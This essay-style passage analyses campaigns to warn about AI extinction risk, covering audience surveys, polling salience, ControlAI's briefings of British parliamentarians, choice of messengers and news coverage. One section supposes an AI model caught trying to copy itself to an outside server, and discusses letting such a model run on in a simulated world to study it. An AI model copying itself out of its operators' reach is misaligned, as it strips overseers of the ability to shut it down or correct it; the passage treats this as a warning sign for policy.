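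Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and the rest didn't change it. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

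These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, their median estimate was already around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent for AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the social pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. It ended that evening, so it can't show whether the effect lasted. The shift was larger among newcomers, but 15 people are too few to base a campaign on.

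### Agreement without salience

In a July 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that in Britain, YouGov found for ControlAI that 87 percent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release and 79 percent wanted an AI regulator. These majorities are large, but the pollsters had raised the subject.

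Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 29 percent named the government or political leadership, 20 percent immigration, 11 percent the economy in general and 8 percent inflation. The AI Futures Project forecast that 4 percent would name AI in 2027, which is less than any of these shares. In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

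Salience can also change much faster than agreement. The share of Americans naming immigration was 19 percent in December 2025, 10 percent in January and 20 percent in February, while Pew's figure for concern about AI barely moved in three years. Timing a warning to an event therefore probably raises salience more than it changes beliefs, but that salience can fade within a month.

A lawmaker might agree with a large majority of voters and still not act on a bill if few of those voters would change their vote over it. Suppose that 80 percent of a district's 300,000 voters want AI regulation, but only one in 200 of those supporters, or 1,200 people, would change their vote over it. An industry group that disliked the lawmaker's position might change more votes than that with advertising. García Martínez writes that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million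 through two political groups before the 2026 elections.

Trippenbach and colleagues draw on research finding that when the public gives an issue little weight, interest groups and institutions mostly decide what happens. This is their main reason for wanting to mobilise the public. It is also why they prefer to talk about jobs and children, which people already care about.

### Briefing British lawmakers

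ControlAI had no contacts among British parliamentarians when it began asking them for meetings in late 2024. García Martínez found that 80 to 85 percent of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for mediocre chicken recipes. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. MPs typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituents' problems.

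By May 2025, ControlAI had held more than 70 briefings, and one in three of the lawmakers it briefed had publicly supported its campaign. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that the campaign had 125 supporters a year later, including 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who hadn't signed before a meeting did so afterward.

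These figures are self-reported by ControlAI or by lgonza, whose group works with ControlAI and declares the conflict of interest. Signatures are public, so outsiders can check the names, but they can't easily check the conversion rate or the reasons people gave in private. The lawmakers had also agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more receptive than their colleagues. Independent surveys of legislators' views on extinction risk seem scarce. A useful one would question a random sample of legislators, including some who had turned ControlAI down, before and after an event like the Hugging Face attack.

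The wording of the statement made it easier to sign than García Martínez's account suggests. It says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that superintelligence would compromise security, and asks the government to introduce the binding regulation it promised. A signatory therefore reports other people's warning about extinction and asks ministers to keep a promise. The statement does not mention the ban that ControlAI wants.

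According to García Martínez, the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, because signing seemed risky when nobody else had. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues. This resembles the smoke experiment, in which people took their cue from how others reacted. She found that political party affected the meetings less than personal background, such as training in computer science or an interest in environmental problems that also require international cooperation. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to ask what they could do. Since then she has tried to mention practical steps earlier.

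The briefings have clearly affected the agenda, but they have not yet led to a decision to restrict AI. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, and in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* Andrea also credits the group's work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it by May. Sobel has also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

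### What would alarm a security official?

Backbench MPs don't run the agencies that would handle an AI emergency, and the officials who do may respond to different events. Suppose a company catches an AI model trying to copy itself to an outside server. Many AI researchers would be alarmed, because a model that escaped could make more copies and become very hard to switch off. An official who didn't know that argument might conclude that something strange had happened and the company had fixed it.

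Some people who expect governments to lead the response think other events would impress security officials more. These include an AI system designing a new weapon of mass destruction, breaking into critical infrastructure or giving a country a sudden military advantage. They admit this is partly guesswork. But such events may provide little evidence about whether anyone can control AI. An official could respond by guarding the technology more closely or building it faster, as American officials did after Sputnik.

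One suggestion is to make an escape attempt easier to understand. If researchers caught a model trying to escape, they could let it continue in a simulated world and see what it did next. An official might dismiss a copied file, but would find it harder to dismiss a model that then tried to make a biological weapon. Another suggestion is to persuade intelligence analysts that certain events are warning signs, because officials pay attention when their own agencies report that a predicted sign has appeared. Someone would have to do this before the events happened, while public interest was low.

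### Persuading officials first, or the public?

The case for starting with officials is that they know little about AI and can learn a lot in one meeting. They can ask basic questions in private, before their party has taken a side. This approach also takes few staff. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months with about three people working on the British Parliament. lgonza compares this with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that relied on pressure from constituents and took about five and a half years to gain the support of 246 parliamentarians, who already knew the subject well.

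The case for starting with the public is that officials can reject a private warning, as Churchill did when Niels Bohr approached him. Companies also have far better private access to officials. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, so this doesn't prove undue influence, but a small charity is unlikely to outcompete them through private meetings.

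Public pressure has also achieved more than ControlAI has so far. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began its "Big Ask" campaign for a law to cut carbon emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion. The government announced a climate bill within 18 months, and it became law in 2008. The campaign asked for a specific bill on a subject most people already accepted. Greenpeace later collected climate pledges from 223,737 voters, but these led to only about 10,000 emails to candidates, so even a large number of worried people may put little pressure on legislators.

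Private briefings and public campaigns overlap more than this argument suggests. ControlAI's private meetings end with a request for a public signature, and constituents' emails made some MPs more willing to talk. Private briefings also don't depend on the news, so campaigners can hold them when a public campaign would get little attention.

### Scientists, former employees and company heads

García Martínez realised early that an unknown policy adviser who says AI could kill everyone has to prove it on the spot. She now shows lawmakers the 2023 extinction statement and lets them read the names. Some are surprised to see that the people building AI signed it, and one said, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates."

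Some lawmakers object that company heads exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. García Martínez replies that scientists such as Bengio and Hinton give the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars. This is a good defense of the warning, though it doesn't show that the company heads are sincere.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction attracted the investment. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush to build AI made people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings helped companies raise money, critics would still need to show that this distracted anyone from present harms. The paper also argues that agreements at OpenAI seemed designed to restrict discussion of all harms, which would be strange if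 the company wanted to use extinction as a distraction.

Company heads can both believe a warning and profit from it, so their motives don't determine whether it is true, but they do affect who will listen. In Seismic's five-country survey, 42 percent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. A company head who warns about AI can also expect to be asked why the company keeps building it.

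Departing employees avoid that question and know how the companies work, which helped Jacob Coxon's post, but confidentiality agreements may prevent them from giving evidence. Independent scientists have fewer conflicts of interest, but most people outside the field don't know their names, and other scientists contradict them. None of the three public opinion studies above compared the same warning from these different messengers. Researchers could do so cheaply by showing randomly assigned groups the same text under different names.

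### What newspapers had already told them

Audiences also differ in what they have already read. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Half discussed effects on society, such as job losses and political manipulation, and only 7.24 percent discussed existential risk. That share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent each, and lowest in Africa.

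*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second study by the same researchers, covered six countries and found that 44.6 percent of South African articles discussed social, economic and environmental harms, compared with 25.1 percent of Israeli ones. Australian and British outlets wrote more than American outlets about deliberate misuse, including cyberattacks and disinformation. A wave of layoffs might therefore be a good time to address South African readers, while a cyberattack might be a better time to address British ones.

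American outlets also differed by political leaning. Right-wing outlets gave more of their coverage to misuse (43.1 percent, against 36.2 percent for left-wing outlets), but their concern was often that governments or companies might use AI to promote left-wing views. When they covered the safety of AI systems, right-wing outlets tended to write about extinction or loss of control, and left-wing outlets about unreliable safeguards. Worldwide, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-wing outlets.

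These percentages are approximate because the researchers could use only articles that were free to read, and a language model did most of the sorting. In the study of 27 countries, the model put about 15 percent of a test sample into plainly wrong categories.

The political pattern has also changed since the articles appeared, and liberals now worry much more than conservatives about AI ending humanity. Campaigners who used the older coverage to decide which Americans to approach first would have misjudged both groups.
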